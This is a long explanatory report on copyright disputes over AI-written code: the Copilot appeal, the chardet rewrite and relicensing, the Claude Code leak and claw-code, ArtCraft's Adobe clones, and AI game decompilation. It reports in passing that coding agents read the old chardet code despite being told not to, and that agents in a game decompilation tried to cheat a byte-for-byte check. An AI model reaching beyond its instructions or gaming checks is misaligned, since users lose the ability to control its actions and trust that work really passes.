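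Contreras had described the case differently two months earlier, telling his audience that the developers were complaining about both the training and the output. But the appeal concerned a claim Tigar had dismissed, and appeal judges seldom rule on a theory the trial judge never examined.

Whether a company may strip notices from its training data is still undecided in the Ninth Circuit, and another plaintiff could raise the question with better evidence. GitHub's own 2021 study weakens the simplest version of the theory, that GitHub removed every licence before training. Copilot had seen the text of the GPL often enough to recite it, so GitHub had evidently left some licences in. A plaintiff would have to find out what the engineers did to the rest, or persuade a court that training a model to leave out a notice amounts to removing it.

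Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that it is "very easy to overread this decision". The judges did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright or whether training is fair use, and the programmers had raised neither question. Sandler noted that the judges acknowledged the output might infringe. They refused to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims", but a programmer whose code comes out of Copilot can still bring an ordinary infringement claim, which this group chose not to do. Thomson Reuters brought such a claim against Ross and won on appeal thirteen days after the Copilot decision.

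### What the ruling means for publishers

The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* had added a notice claim to their infringement claim over song lyrics. On 17 September, the day after the Copilot ruling, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the ruling supported its request to throw out the notice claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

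The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds Lee, who sits in California, and probably defeats any notice claim that depends only on Claude printing lyrics without the songwriters' names. But the publishers have also alleged that, to extract text from web pages, Anthropic chose software that omitted the copyright notices. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not consider this kind of "input" theory.

Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that, in another case, a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used in AI training, though the artist may amend the claim.

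The news site Raw Story sued OpenAI in New York in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from its articles before training on them. Like the programmers, it did not claim copyright infringement. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November for lack of standing because she saw no concrete injury. She reasoned that ChatGPT draws on so much text that the chance of its reproducing one of Raw Story's articles was remote. Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, let another news site, The Intercept, proceed with a similar claim.

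Raw Story appealed to the Second Circuit, which set the argument for 18 March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The Ninth Circuit's view of standing does not bind that court, and the facts differ materially. The programmers could point to their own code in Copilot's output, while Raw Story complained mainly about what OpenAI had done to its articles before anyone typed a prompt. An owner who cannot produce an example of the output has much less evidence to show a court.

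That requirement is harder on obscure authors than on famous ones, as it was with memorised books.

The Copilot ruling itself favours neither large nor small owners, since the publishers who backed the programmers lost the same legal theory on the same day. But the publishers could better withstand the loss. If Lee throws out the music publishers' notice claim, they still have their infringement claim. The programmers have only their contract claims left, and Raw Story's complaint contained only a notice claim.

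### The licence as a contract

Tigar let the claim for breach of the open-source licences proceed in 2024. The companies could argue that notice requirements are conditions, like the terms in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, so ignoring them is infringement rather than breach of contract. The Decoder reports that Tigar allowed the claim even assuming the terms resembled conditions. Duane O'Brien, who runs the OSI, told Vaughan-Nichols after the appeal that the district court still had to decide whether the companies had honoured the licences.

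The contract claim avoids the point on which the programmers lost their appeal, because leaving out a notice that the MIT licence requires is a breach whether or not anybody removed it from an earlier copy. A programmer can also sue for breach of contract without registering the code.

The programmers still have to show that the companies accepted the licences. GitHub can argue that it never needed them, because users who upload code agree to terms of service that separately permit GitHub to store, analyse and display it. That argument would be harder for OpenAI, which did not run the site. Fair use may also come back into the case here, because both companies can argue that if it allowed them to copy the code, they had no reason to accept anybody's licence.

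The programmers' other contract claim is that GitHub broke its own terms. Those terms say that the permission users give GitHub does not include a right to sell their code, and the programmers argue that charging for Copilot does just that. GitHub can reply that it is selling a tool that writes code, not any particular user's files. The claim is strongest where Copilot reproduces a user's function nearly verbatim, which GitHub's own study suggests is uncommon.

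Even a programmer who wins may collect little. Contract damages are meant to put people in the position they would have been in if the other side had kept its promise, and it is hard to put a price on a missing name in a free file. One exception is code that is also sold under a commercial licence. In 2017 a federal judge in California let Artifex sue the software maker Hancom for breach of the GPL over Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files that Artifex also sold commercially. The judge later allowed a jury to use the value of the commercial licence to work out damages. Most open-source projects sell no such licence, so their maintainers would need to ask instead for an order requiring the company to attach the notices or stop supplying the code.

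## Rewriting an open-source program with AI to change its licence

Anyone who dislikes a program's licence may write a new program that does the same job, provided they copy none of the original's protected expression. This used to be so expensive that people mostly complied with the licence instead. In February 2026 a volunteer named Dan Blanchard used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a replacement for chardet, a Python library downloaded more than 130 million times a month. The work took five days, and he moved the library from a copyleft licence to a permissive one. Its original author objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

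### The clean-room method

In 1982 Compaq wanted to sell computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. It needed a compatible BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and connects other software to the hardware, but IBM owned the copyright in the original. One team of Compaq engineers took IBM's BIOS apart and wrote a specification of what it did, and another team wrote a new BIOS from the specification (Willison, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, 2026). The intellectual-property firm Marks & Clerk stresses that the two teams were completely separate. Phoenix Technologies also reverse engineered IBM's BIOS (Plagiarism Today, *Cleanroom as a Service*, 2026).

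The method leaves the copyright owner without proof of access. The engineers who wrote Compaq's code had not seen IBM's, so any resemblance had to come from the specification or the hardware. A company that works this way keeps the specification and a record of who read what, because it may have to show a judge years later that its engineers never saw the original code. If the specification's writers describe how the old program is organised inside, and not just what it does, they may pass protected expression to the engineers writing the new code.

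A US court considered clean-room evidence in a dispute between Intel and NEC over microcode, the tiny instructions embedded in a processor that help run it. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode of its 8086 and 8088 chips. The court heard about an engineer who had written his own microcode for the same hardware without seeing either company's. NEC argued that his version was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences, Tech Monitor reported. In February 1989 Judge William Gray ruled that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had not proved infringement. He treated the clean-room version as "persuasive evidence" for NEC, according to SmarterMSP. Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had distributed chips without a copyright notice, so Intel would have lost anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses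 NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

NEC used the engineer's version as a comparison and did not sell it. If someone who has never seen Intel's code writes similar code, the similarity is probably due to the hardware. Researchers now use the same kind of comparison to test AI rewrites.

Copyright law does not require a clean room, so a programmer who has read the old code may still write a lawful replacement. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers had copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS while developing a program that imitated the console, and the Ninth Circuit found fair use because the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, calls the clean-room method "just an optimization in case of litigation". A programmer who uses it can still infringe if the specification is too detailed.

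### How chardet changed its licence

Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, such as whether a file's bytes stand for Western European or Japanese characters. Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006 by converting Mozilla's detection code to Python. It was licensed under the LGPL, which is less restrictive than the GPL. Proprietary programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Blanchard took over the project the next year.

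In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with every copy of the language and accepts only permissively licensed code. Chardet's licence, the LGPL, ruled it out. In 2021 Blanchard wrote of changing the licence, "Believe me, if we could, I would" (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). He could not change it on his own because he did not own all the code. The Linux distribution Debian lists Netscape, Mozilla, Pilgrim, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard as copyright holders.

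He also had technical reasons for a rewrite. Version 6 identified 88% of his test files correctly but processed only 11 files a second, and it slowed down with every language he added.

Blanchard typed his requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep the name and the public interface, use no GPL or LGPL code, and be fast and accurate on the test data. He used Claude to turn the list into a design document. Then he started an empty code repository, told Claude not to look at the old code, and reviewed and tested what it wrote. The result had about 4,000 lines of Python and ran 41 times as fast as its predecessor. In early March 2026 he released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

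Within days Pilgrim broke more than a decade of silence and wrote on GitHub that the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and had therefore not worked in a clean room. He said that adding a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights, and he asked them to restore the LGPL.

Blanchard agreed that the separation between readers and writers "did not exist here". But he called a clean room a means to an end and said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent of the old.

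### What Claude read during the rewrite

Blanchard later published every transcript and a log of each time Claude opened the old code. On the first day, a subagent (a helper process that Claude had started) tried twice to browse his copy of the old project, and he refused permission both times. The other attempts to open the old code succeeded.

| Date | What Claude read | Who decided | What it took |
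|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions; which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | A short file in two old versions | Claude, while preparing a speed comparison Blanchard had requested | Names and types of inputs |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, all 567 lines | Claude's subagents | Public names, a threshold of 0.20 and a table of renamed encodings |

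The log corrects Blanchard's first reply to Pilgrim, in which he wrote that Claude started "with no access to the old source tree". Willison had already noticed from the published plans that Claude consulted `charsets.py`.

Blanchard had written nearly all of the three files that he told Claude to read, and a contributor may license his own work as he likes. The reading on 27 February is harder to defend. He admits that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla and that he had been trying to avoid this exposure. His main answer is that Claude had finished and saved the detection engine two days earlier, so this session produced only the wrappers that let old programs call the new version. He adds that the wrappers had bugs that took weeks to fix, which would be odd if Claude had copied them.

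He also points out that Git, the software that records a project's history, credits him with 510 of the file's 567 lines and Pilgrim with 32. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Git credits a line to the last person who changed it, even if they changed only part of it.

### What the similarity scores measure

Blanchard took most of the measurements with JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch students copying each other's programs. It turns each program into a sequence of tokens that record its syntax, ignoring names and layout, and looks for long runs that both programs share. Renaming every variable therefore doesn't lower the score. Blanchard published two figures for each pair of versions.

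| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

JPlag found 47 matching tokens between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The maximum divides them by the length of the shorter program, here the new one:

47 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.3%

The average divides twice the number of matching tokens by the combined length of both programs. The old version had about 283,000 lines of automatically generated language tables, so the average is close to zero. The 0.04% and 1.29% figures are therefore based on the same 47 tokens. The 1.29% figure comes from Blanchard's first reply and is almost identical to his later 1.30%.

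The maximum similarity is more informative than the average, as the comparison between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 shows. Blanchard himself regards version 6.0.0 as a derivative of the LGPL code, yet its average similarity to version 5.2.0 was only 3.3% because he had added so many tables. The maximum was still 80% because the detection code was unchanged. Reports that contrast 0.04% for the rewrite with 80% or more for earlier versions are comparing an average with a maximum.

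Hardly anything matched on either measure. The 47 tokens came from a list of imports, the standard way of setting up a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag matched with an unrelated block of variables. A second tool, Copydetect, which compares file by file, gave one pair of files a score of 59%, but the new file is a three-line launcher like those in most Python packages. Copydetect also found two overlaps of more substance, a way of counting zero bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that anyone solving the problem would arrive at both.

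The similarity scores are good evidence that Claude did not paste in old code. They are weaker evidence against Pilgrim's objection, which was about the old program's influence on people who knew it well. Corbet gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, which looks nothing like Python. The similarity would be very low, but most people would still call the result a derived work.

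### Low scores with the original in plain view

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested how much a low similarity score proves. They gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects, with the original code in the working folder, and asked for a complete redesign of each. They told the agents to repair each result until it passed a set of behavioural tests, and never edited the code themselves. Three agents rewrote each project three times, for a total of 54 rewrites.

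Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag's average measure and six scored below 5%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals. Chardet's 1.29% is in the same range. An independent program would be expected to score that low, but a rewrite by an agent that had the original open could too.

The score also depended heavily on luck. Claude rewrote one project three times from identical instructions and got 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. In every combination of project and agent, the lowest of the three runs scored 17.2% or less. Someone who wants a low score could therefore run the agent three times and publish only the lowest. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this, and his published transcripts make it unlikely, but readers can't rule it out from a score alone.

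The researchers then looked for subtler traces, such as which outside libraries a rewrite used and which unusual constants and strings it kept. On average the rewrites kept 48% of these details, while unrelated projects shared 13%. This overlap does not prove copying, because one of the researchers also wrote a fresh version of each project from a description, and these versions shared about as many of the details. A face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it. The fresh versions serve the same purpose as the engineer's microcode in NEC's defence, but they are weaker evidence because the researcher had read the originals and had to aim for a JPlag score of zero.

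The projects in this experiment were mostly applications that call other people's machine-learning libraries. Chardet's value lies in its own algorithms, so rewriting it might leave different traces.

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a true clean room. An agent read a project, wrote specifications for its parts along with tests, then lost access to the source and rebuilt the project from the specifications. Only rewrites that passed the tests were kept. The researchers then tested how well detection tools could identify pairs of projects that shared an origin. The best of the tools that could process every pair scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the original first 22% of the time. The original ranked first and also scored as more similar to the rewrite than to independent programs of the same kind in only 1% of cases.

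Hu and colleagues count every one of these rewrites as derived from its source, however little the two resemble each other, but they describe this as a technical record, not a legal finding. The distinction matters because courts that follow *Altai* exclude a program's functions before comparing what remains. A rewrite that keeps only the behaviour may therefore escape detection and also give the original's owner no copyright claim. Detection tools mostly compare text and syntax, though, while a court can also find that someone copied a program's structure.

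### Blanchard's long exposure

Blanchard had worked on chardet for more than a decade, so he had access to its code. Copying unconsciously can still infringe copyright, as a court ruled in George Harrison's case, and Blanchard says he chose Claude partly for this reason. He expected people to doubt that code he typed himself was independent, and having Claude write it meant that the details did not come from his own habits. But he also wrote the design that Claude followed, so his knowledge could still have shaped the program's structure.

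Blanchard's best answer is to compare the structures. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, each tracking its own confidence as it read the text byte by byte. Version 7 passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. The scoring also changed, from four likelihood categories to a continuous statistical measure. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun argued at a conference that the question is whether the old program's architecture survives, and he accepted that a rewrite with a genuinely new one could be lawful. Blanchard also looked at encoding detectors by Google and for Firefox that were written without working from Mozilla's old code. They use similar techniques, such as ruling out impossible encodings before scoring the rest. A court would probably exclude from the comparison any technique that independent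 programmers keep arriving at.

Blanchard made this comparison himself and has an interest in the result, but he published both programs and the transcripts, so anyone can check whether a protected structure survived.

### The model's training on chardet

Claude had probably been exposed to chardet too, through its training data. Willison thought so but could not confirm it, while Blanchard concedes the point. He asked Claude to describe the old program without searching the web, and it gave a detailed account of the detectors and how they worked together. It also left out several detectors, got one formula wrong, and made up names for parts that have none in the source. Blanchard concluded that Claude had learned the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the code.

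His test was a reasonable start, but it doesn't measure memorisation, because a model may describe a program badly and still recite parts of it word for word, or describe it well without being able to recite any of it.

For infringement, Claude's training matters only if protected material ended up in version 7 of chardet, and nobody has found any there. It matters more for the claim that Claude can stand in for the second team in a clean room. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, argues in *The Chardet Controversy* that using AI puts a "neutral actor" between the person who writes the specification and the new code. An engineer who had studied chardet would not count as neutral, and Claude was very likely trained on it. Moumoula and colleagues think that anyone who claims to have run a clean room with an agent should disclose this limit, since nobody can separate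 a model from its training.

### The name, the interface and the tests

Critics also objected that Blanchard had reused three things from the old project, including its interface. He kept the interface so that existing programs would work without changes, and he has a good argument for doing so under *Google v. Oracle*.

Many commentators thought the real mistake was keeping the name chardet. Kladaric, in *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, objects that Blanchard called the code independent of the existing program but released it as that program's next version. Blanchard replies that under a new name many projects would never have switched, and their users would have missed the speed and accuracy gains. The name proves little under copyright law, because it doesn't affect whether the program is a copy. Meeker treats the name as a trademark question, and thinks Blanchard may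 effectively control it after maintaining the project for so long.

Blanchard tested the new version on the project's collection of test files. Checking a program's answers this way compares behaviour, which copyright does not protect. Copying the files into a new package may infringe copyright, but the claim might not be Pilgrim's. According to Debian's copyright notes, the project collected its test files over the years from random places, mostly without detailed copyright information. Judging by the file names, some appear to be other people's web pages.

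### What the licensing experts concluded

Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that version 7 must be under the LGPL. He wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one or offered another workable theory of how Blanchard had broken the licence. He added that he would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about the copyright question and calls Blanchard's effort one of the more conscientious she has seen.

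Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, reached a similar practical conclusion with less enthusiasm. He advised people not to reject an AI-written open-source program because of legal risk if somebody has verified that it is not similar to other works. "My present conclusion is that the wrong side may have won, but they won," he wrote. He reasoned that the law mainly covers literal copying and that AI does not copy literally. Both claims are too simple, because American courts can find infringement in a program's structure and models sometimes repeat code word for word. His advice can still hold, but verifying low similarity has to involve more than a single JPlag score.

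Pilgrim's claim looks weak on the published evidence. His strongest point is that the people and the tool that made version 7 had both been exposed to the old code, which proves access but not copying. If any code was copied, it is most likely in the compatibility code that Claude wrote after reading `universaldetector.py`.

A weak legal claim can still deter users. An Nvidia employee, speaking only for himself, called the new version "absolutely toxic" and doubted that his company's lawyers would approve it. To avoid the question of whether anyone can own AI-written code, Blanchard later moved chardet from the MIT licence to 0BSD, which does not require users to keep a copyright notice.

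### Finding out what a model copied

In an ordinary clean-room case, lawyers can question the engineers under oath about what they had read. They can also question a model, but its answers are only generated text. Claude's account of chardet mixed accurate details with constants that never existed, and its explanation of where its own code came from would be no more reliable.

Moumoula and colleagues found that only the session record (the prompts, the logs and the files in the working folder) could show that an agent had seen the original. Blanchard's log, for example, shows that Claude took a threshold of 0.20 and a table of names from the old code, neither of which is among JPlag's three matches.

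A developer can choose which sessions to publish, or delete them all. In a lawsuit, the copyright owner could demand the logs and perhaps ask the AI company for its copies, but an owner who cannot afford to sue has to rely on what the developer releases. Moumoula and colleagues suggest that AI companies could supply the session records instead. A trustworthy system would also have to show that the developer had not run earlier sessions with the old code open.

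Shared bugs and odd numbers would also be good evidence of copying, unless the task or the specification explains them. To find out, an expert could repeat NEC's experiment by having a model that never trained on the program build it from the same specification. If that model produced the same odd details, they probably came from the specification. The experiment is possible in principle because some models have public training data, but those models may not program well enough to finish the job.

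### Rewrites for sale

In March 2026, two programmers who had spoken at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, publicised a service called Malus. It promised customers "liberation from open source license obligations". According to Plagiarism Today, one group of AI bots reads a package's public documentation and writes a specification, and another group writes code from it. The founders meant the site as satire, but 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* found that it belonged to a real company that took money and delivered working clones.

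Malus claims that the bots writing its code were never trained on the original. Plagiarism Today doubts this, because the company does not name the models it uses and it would be hard to train a good coding model without open-source code. The buyer bears the risk even if the seller offers guarantees.

Buying a rewrite may be a bad deal even when it is lawful. Meeker points out that a company that leaves an open-source project to escape its licence must then maintain its own version, which usually costs more than complying. Blanchard avoided this problem because he already ran the project and brought its users with him, but a Malus customer would have a private copy that nobody else fixes.

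The developer Ronacher also began to reimplement readline, a GPL library for editing text on the command line, partly because of its licence. He argues that copyleft has always depended on code being troublesome to rewrite, and that rewriting is no longer troublesome. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) lists readline, the Linux kernel and the GNU compilers as programs that would once have taken skilled engineers years to replace. The web company Vercel reimplemented bash, the GPL-licensed command shell, but according to Ronacher it was visibly upset when someone reimplemented its own framework, Next.js.

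By October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas had reportedly used Claude to recreate seven of Adobe's creative programs, and he described the results as clean-room reimplementations. But Guadamuz (2026) pointed out in *Recreating Adobe* that it was not yet clear how much of the code Claude had written and how much Thomas had guided.

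## Using the same method on companies' proprietary software

When Blanchard replaced chardet, Pilgrim objected publicly, but the new version stayed up. If the law favours companies, a programmer who does the same to a company's product should fare worse. In 2026, outsiders used AI to rebuild Anthropic's coding tool, Adobe's creative programs and several commercial video games, which allows a rough comparison.

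### The leak of Claude Code

Anthropic gives customers Claude Code as a finished program and keeps its source code private. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 31 March 2026 that the company had released the source by accident. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic had published a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program back to its original code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file because of its size (59.8 MB), and it led to about 512,000 lines of code. Copies were on GitHub within hours.

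The leak exposed the harness, the software that selects a model's input, gives it tools and returns the result of each action to it, but not Anthropic's models. Programmers found a feature called dreaming, in which the model reviews its tasks and consolidates its memories, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). Much of the harness's value lay in methods like dreaming, which copyright does not protect.

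Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the DMCA. A hosting company that promptly removes the material named in such a notice avoids liability for its users' copying. GitHub tells owners it "isn't the judge" and checks little beyond whether a notice meets the legal minimum. If a user files a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court.

In response to the notice, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, most of them forks, which are personal copies that stay linked to the original. Live in the Future reported that GitHub disabled the whole network because it had more than 100 forks and Anthropic had stated that most of them infringed as much as the parent did. But the network also included forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public. One developer lost a fork whose only change was an edit to a set of instructions for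 Claude. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown "neither OK, nor legal", PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, acknowledged the mistake, according to ForkLog.

Within hours, Anthropic had narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). The figure of 8,100 counts repositories, although the title and several news reports give it as the number of notices. Jenkins reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories on GitHub in 2025. Anthropic's single notice briefly disabled about a sixth as many.

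GitHub's rule depends on the size of the fork network and on what the owner states, not on the size of the owner. The result can still look like favouritism, because a large company got thousands of innocent repositories disabled without a judge reviewing the claim. Anthropic (2025) had sent GitHub a notice over Claude Code a year earlier, and any volunteer whose code appears on GitHub without its licence can use the same form for free. The process works best against exact copies, and Pilgrim's difficulty with chardet was that the new version was not an exact copy.

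### Claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, woke at four that morning to the news of the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his computer. Before sunrise he had published a Python version of the core features, called claw-code. He explained in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, written as instructkr (2026), that he had used OpenAI's Codex throughout, with a tool called oh-my-codex to coordinate several agents. Within two hours 50,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the repository.

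Jin called the result a "clean-room Python rewrite" that copied no proprietary source, but his own account contradicts the clean-room claim. He wrote that he had studied the exposed code, and that his session with Codex went from "reading the original harness structure" to a working Python program. The repository included a command for checking the port against a local copy of the leak. Jin also reported that the port now mirrored the original's subsystem names and its lists of commands and tools much more closely than before. Writers in a clean room cannot compare their work with the original, and even Blanchard had told Claude to stay away from the old code.

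The project kept the clean-room label when it moved from Python to Rust. In *Present Claw Code as the current Rust product*, Yeachan-Heo, who makes oh-my-codex, recorded a constraint on the documentation: "Legal framing must stay explicit that this is a clean-room Rust implementation". Rewording the documentation afterwards cannot make the earlier work a clean-room implementation.

A reader on Slashdot described a different Rust version that came closer to the method. One agent read the leak and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the program from that specification. If that is accurate, the second agent may have been a better clean team than Claude was for chardet, because Anthropic had kept the source private, so a model was unlikely to have trained on it.

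A program written without a clean room can still be lawful, as chardet may be. Under the *Altai* test, a court would discard whatever the task or Anthropic's models require, which probably includes the basic loop of acting and reading the result, and keep the developers' free choices. The long written instructions to the model would be the easiest part to protect, since they are prose and stay the same when the program is rewritten in Python. Claw-code's maintainers cite independent audits that found no Anthropic source code in it. Jenkins replies that the claim is legally untested without a direct comparison.

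Jenkins also suggests that claw-code is probably a derivative work because, as AI output, it lacks originality of its own. That doesn't follow. A program with no human author may have no copyright, but whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright depends on what it copies from Anthropic's code.

Anthropic also has an authorship problem, because Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code. Copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office refuses to protect expression determined by an AI system rather than a person. Anthropic's engineers directed the work and presumably edited the results, so the company probably owns the copyright in some of the code. But a defendant could make it prove which parts a person wrote, which Pilgrim would not have to do for the code he wrote in 2006.

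Anthropic does not appear to have challenged claw-code, and has not explained why. The project was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April, and the later Rust version continued under a group called UltraWorkers. Readers on Slashdot thought Anthropic could not object without arguing against its own product, because it would have to say that an AI rewrite keeps the original's restrictions. But Anthropic could argue, as Microsoft told the Copyright Office, that training is lawful and that a particular output can still infringe. Or it may simply have decided that a lawsuit would not make the code secret again.

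### Free versions of Adobe's programs

In early October 2026, Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a free set of replacements for Adobe's Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. He did not start from anyone's source code. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Adobe's cancellation fees had annoyed him. He used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September, so if he did all the work with that model, it took him little more than two weeks. Rao (2026), in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*, treats such projects as a response to companies' business practices. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* reports that ArtCraft now also offers a word processor, a spreadsheet, a presentation program and a design tool for engineers.

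Thomas called the programs "super early alpha". Popular AI tested them in *ArtCraft review* (2026) and found the image editor, the drawing program and the PDF tool useful for ordinary jobs. Most professionals could not yet switch, partly because moving files to and from Adobe's programs was unreliable.

ArtCraft bases its clean-room claim on public specifications and on watching how Adobe's programs behave. Its image editor, for instance, relies on Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Guadamuz cautions that nobody has tested the claim. It is more plausible than Jin's, though, because Adobe keeps its source code secret, so Claude is very unlikely to have trained on it. The exception is the first version of Photoshop, from 1990, whose source code the Computer History Museum published in 2013 with Adobe's permission. In this respect, a closed program is easier to rebuild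 safely than an open one such as chardet.

Adobe would struggle to win a copyright case over functions or file formats. It might do better over icons or the look of the screens, but an American precedent limits that as well. Borland copied the entire menu structure of Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet made by what was then one of the largest software companies in the world, so that Lotus users could switch to its own spreadsheet. In 1995 an appeals court held that the menus were a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. The Supreme Court divided evenly the next year, which left the ruling in place.

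Patents are a greater risk to Thomas. A patent covers a method no matter how the programmer came to use it, so even a perfect clean room is no defence, as the law firm Reed Smith points out in its advice on AI rewrites. Adobe holds many patents on image editing.

Adobe does not appear to have sued or made a public demand. Dent (2026), in *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*, still described the clones as a coming threat on 1 November, and Walled Culture expected lawsuits but reported none. Two months is a short time for a large company to prepare a case, so Adobe's silence is weak evidence that it accepts the clones.

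### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Observation was enough for ArtCraft. People who rebuild video games usually go further and take the program itself apart.

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor carries out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) illustrates the difference with a three-line loop that prints "Number 1" to "Number 5". In machine code, the same loop is a column of entries such as `ff 83 00 d1`. Decompilation reverses this process, but it cannot recover the programmers' comments or most of the names they chose, so someone has to work out what each function does and rename it.

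Game hobbyists often set themselves a stricter goal, called matching decompilation. They write source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the bytes the game company shipped. This used to take volunteers years for a game of moderate size. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the job suits AI agents because the original file shows whether each attempt is correct. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without a person checking its work. In several of the games that reached milestones in autumn 2026, agents were finishing work that volunteers had spent five or six years on.

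Maurice Heumann had AI agents rebuild the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, which he calls only "a popular first-person shooter" on his blog. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the code ran after a month but behaved wrongly, so he added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents at first tried to cheat. After three months they had written 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or more than $200,000 without them.

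His caution makes sense. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) describes fan decompilations as technically legal because the developers use no leaked material, leave out the art and sound, and make players supply their own copy of the game. Those precautions help avoid infringing the copyright in the art and sound, but they do little about the program, which has its own copyright. Source code that compiles to the same bytes reproduces that program by design, and the percentage that a project displays as progress would be useful evidence for the game company. *Sony v. Connectix* does not cover this, because a matching decompilation puts the copied program into the finished product. A hobbyist could still argue that the project is fair use because it is research, and that argument would be stronger for a study of how an old game works than for a playable copy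 of it.

Game companies have sued over less automated work. In 2021 Take-Two had GitHub remove code that fans had reconstructed from two *Grand Theft Auto* games. Some of the programmers filed counter-notices, and GitHub restored the code. Take-Two then sued them in California. An owner whose takedown is contested in this way has to be ready to go to court.

The site that tracked these projects' progress, decomp.dev, closed for another reason. It dates from 2024, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Its administrator, known as Encounter, announced the closure on 15 October 2026, for reasons quoted in Koebler (2026), *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Encounter accepted that AI speeds up the work considerably when people guide and review it, but said others had been making "hostile forks", taking a project that volunteers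 had half finished in public, completing it with AI and contributing almost nothing back. Some raced to release barely working PC versions while the volunteers were still decompiling.

So an open community was among the first to lose from AI decompilation, because its habit of publishing unfinished work made it easy to overtake. Small game studios have lost too. Koebler reports their complaints that people regularly use AI to copy their games without looking at the code. Their programs are as closed as Activision's, but that has not protected them from such clones.

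### What closed software has that published code lacks

The owner of a closed program has four defences besides copyright. The first is that outsiders do not have the source code, so an agent has to infer the program from its behaviour or decompile it. Guadamuz reports that Claude, when he asked about its abilities, described itself as much less reliable on large, deliberately scrambled programs. That was one model's description of itself in October 2026, and models will probably get better at this. If the software runs on the owner's servers, outsiders do not have even the machine code.

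In the United States, trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the federal statute expressly treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful ways to learn a secret, so Thomas is safe under that law if he only studied programs he was entitled to use.

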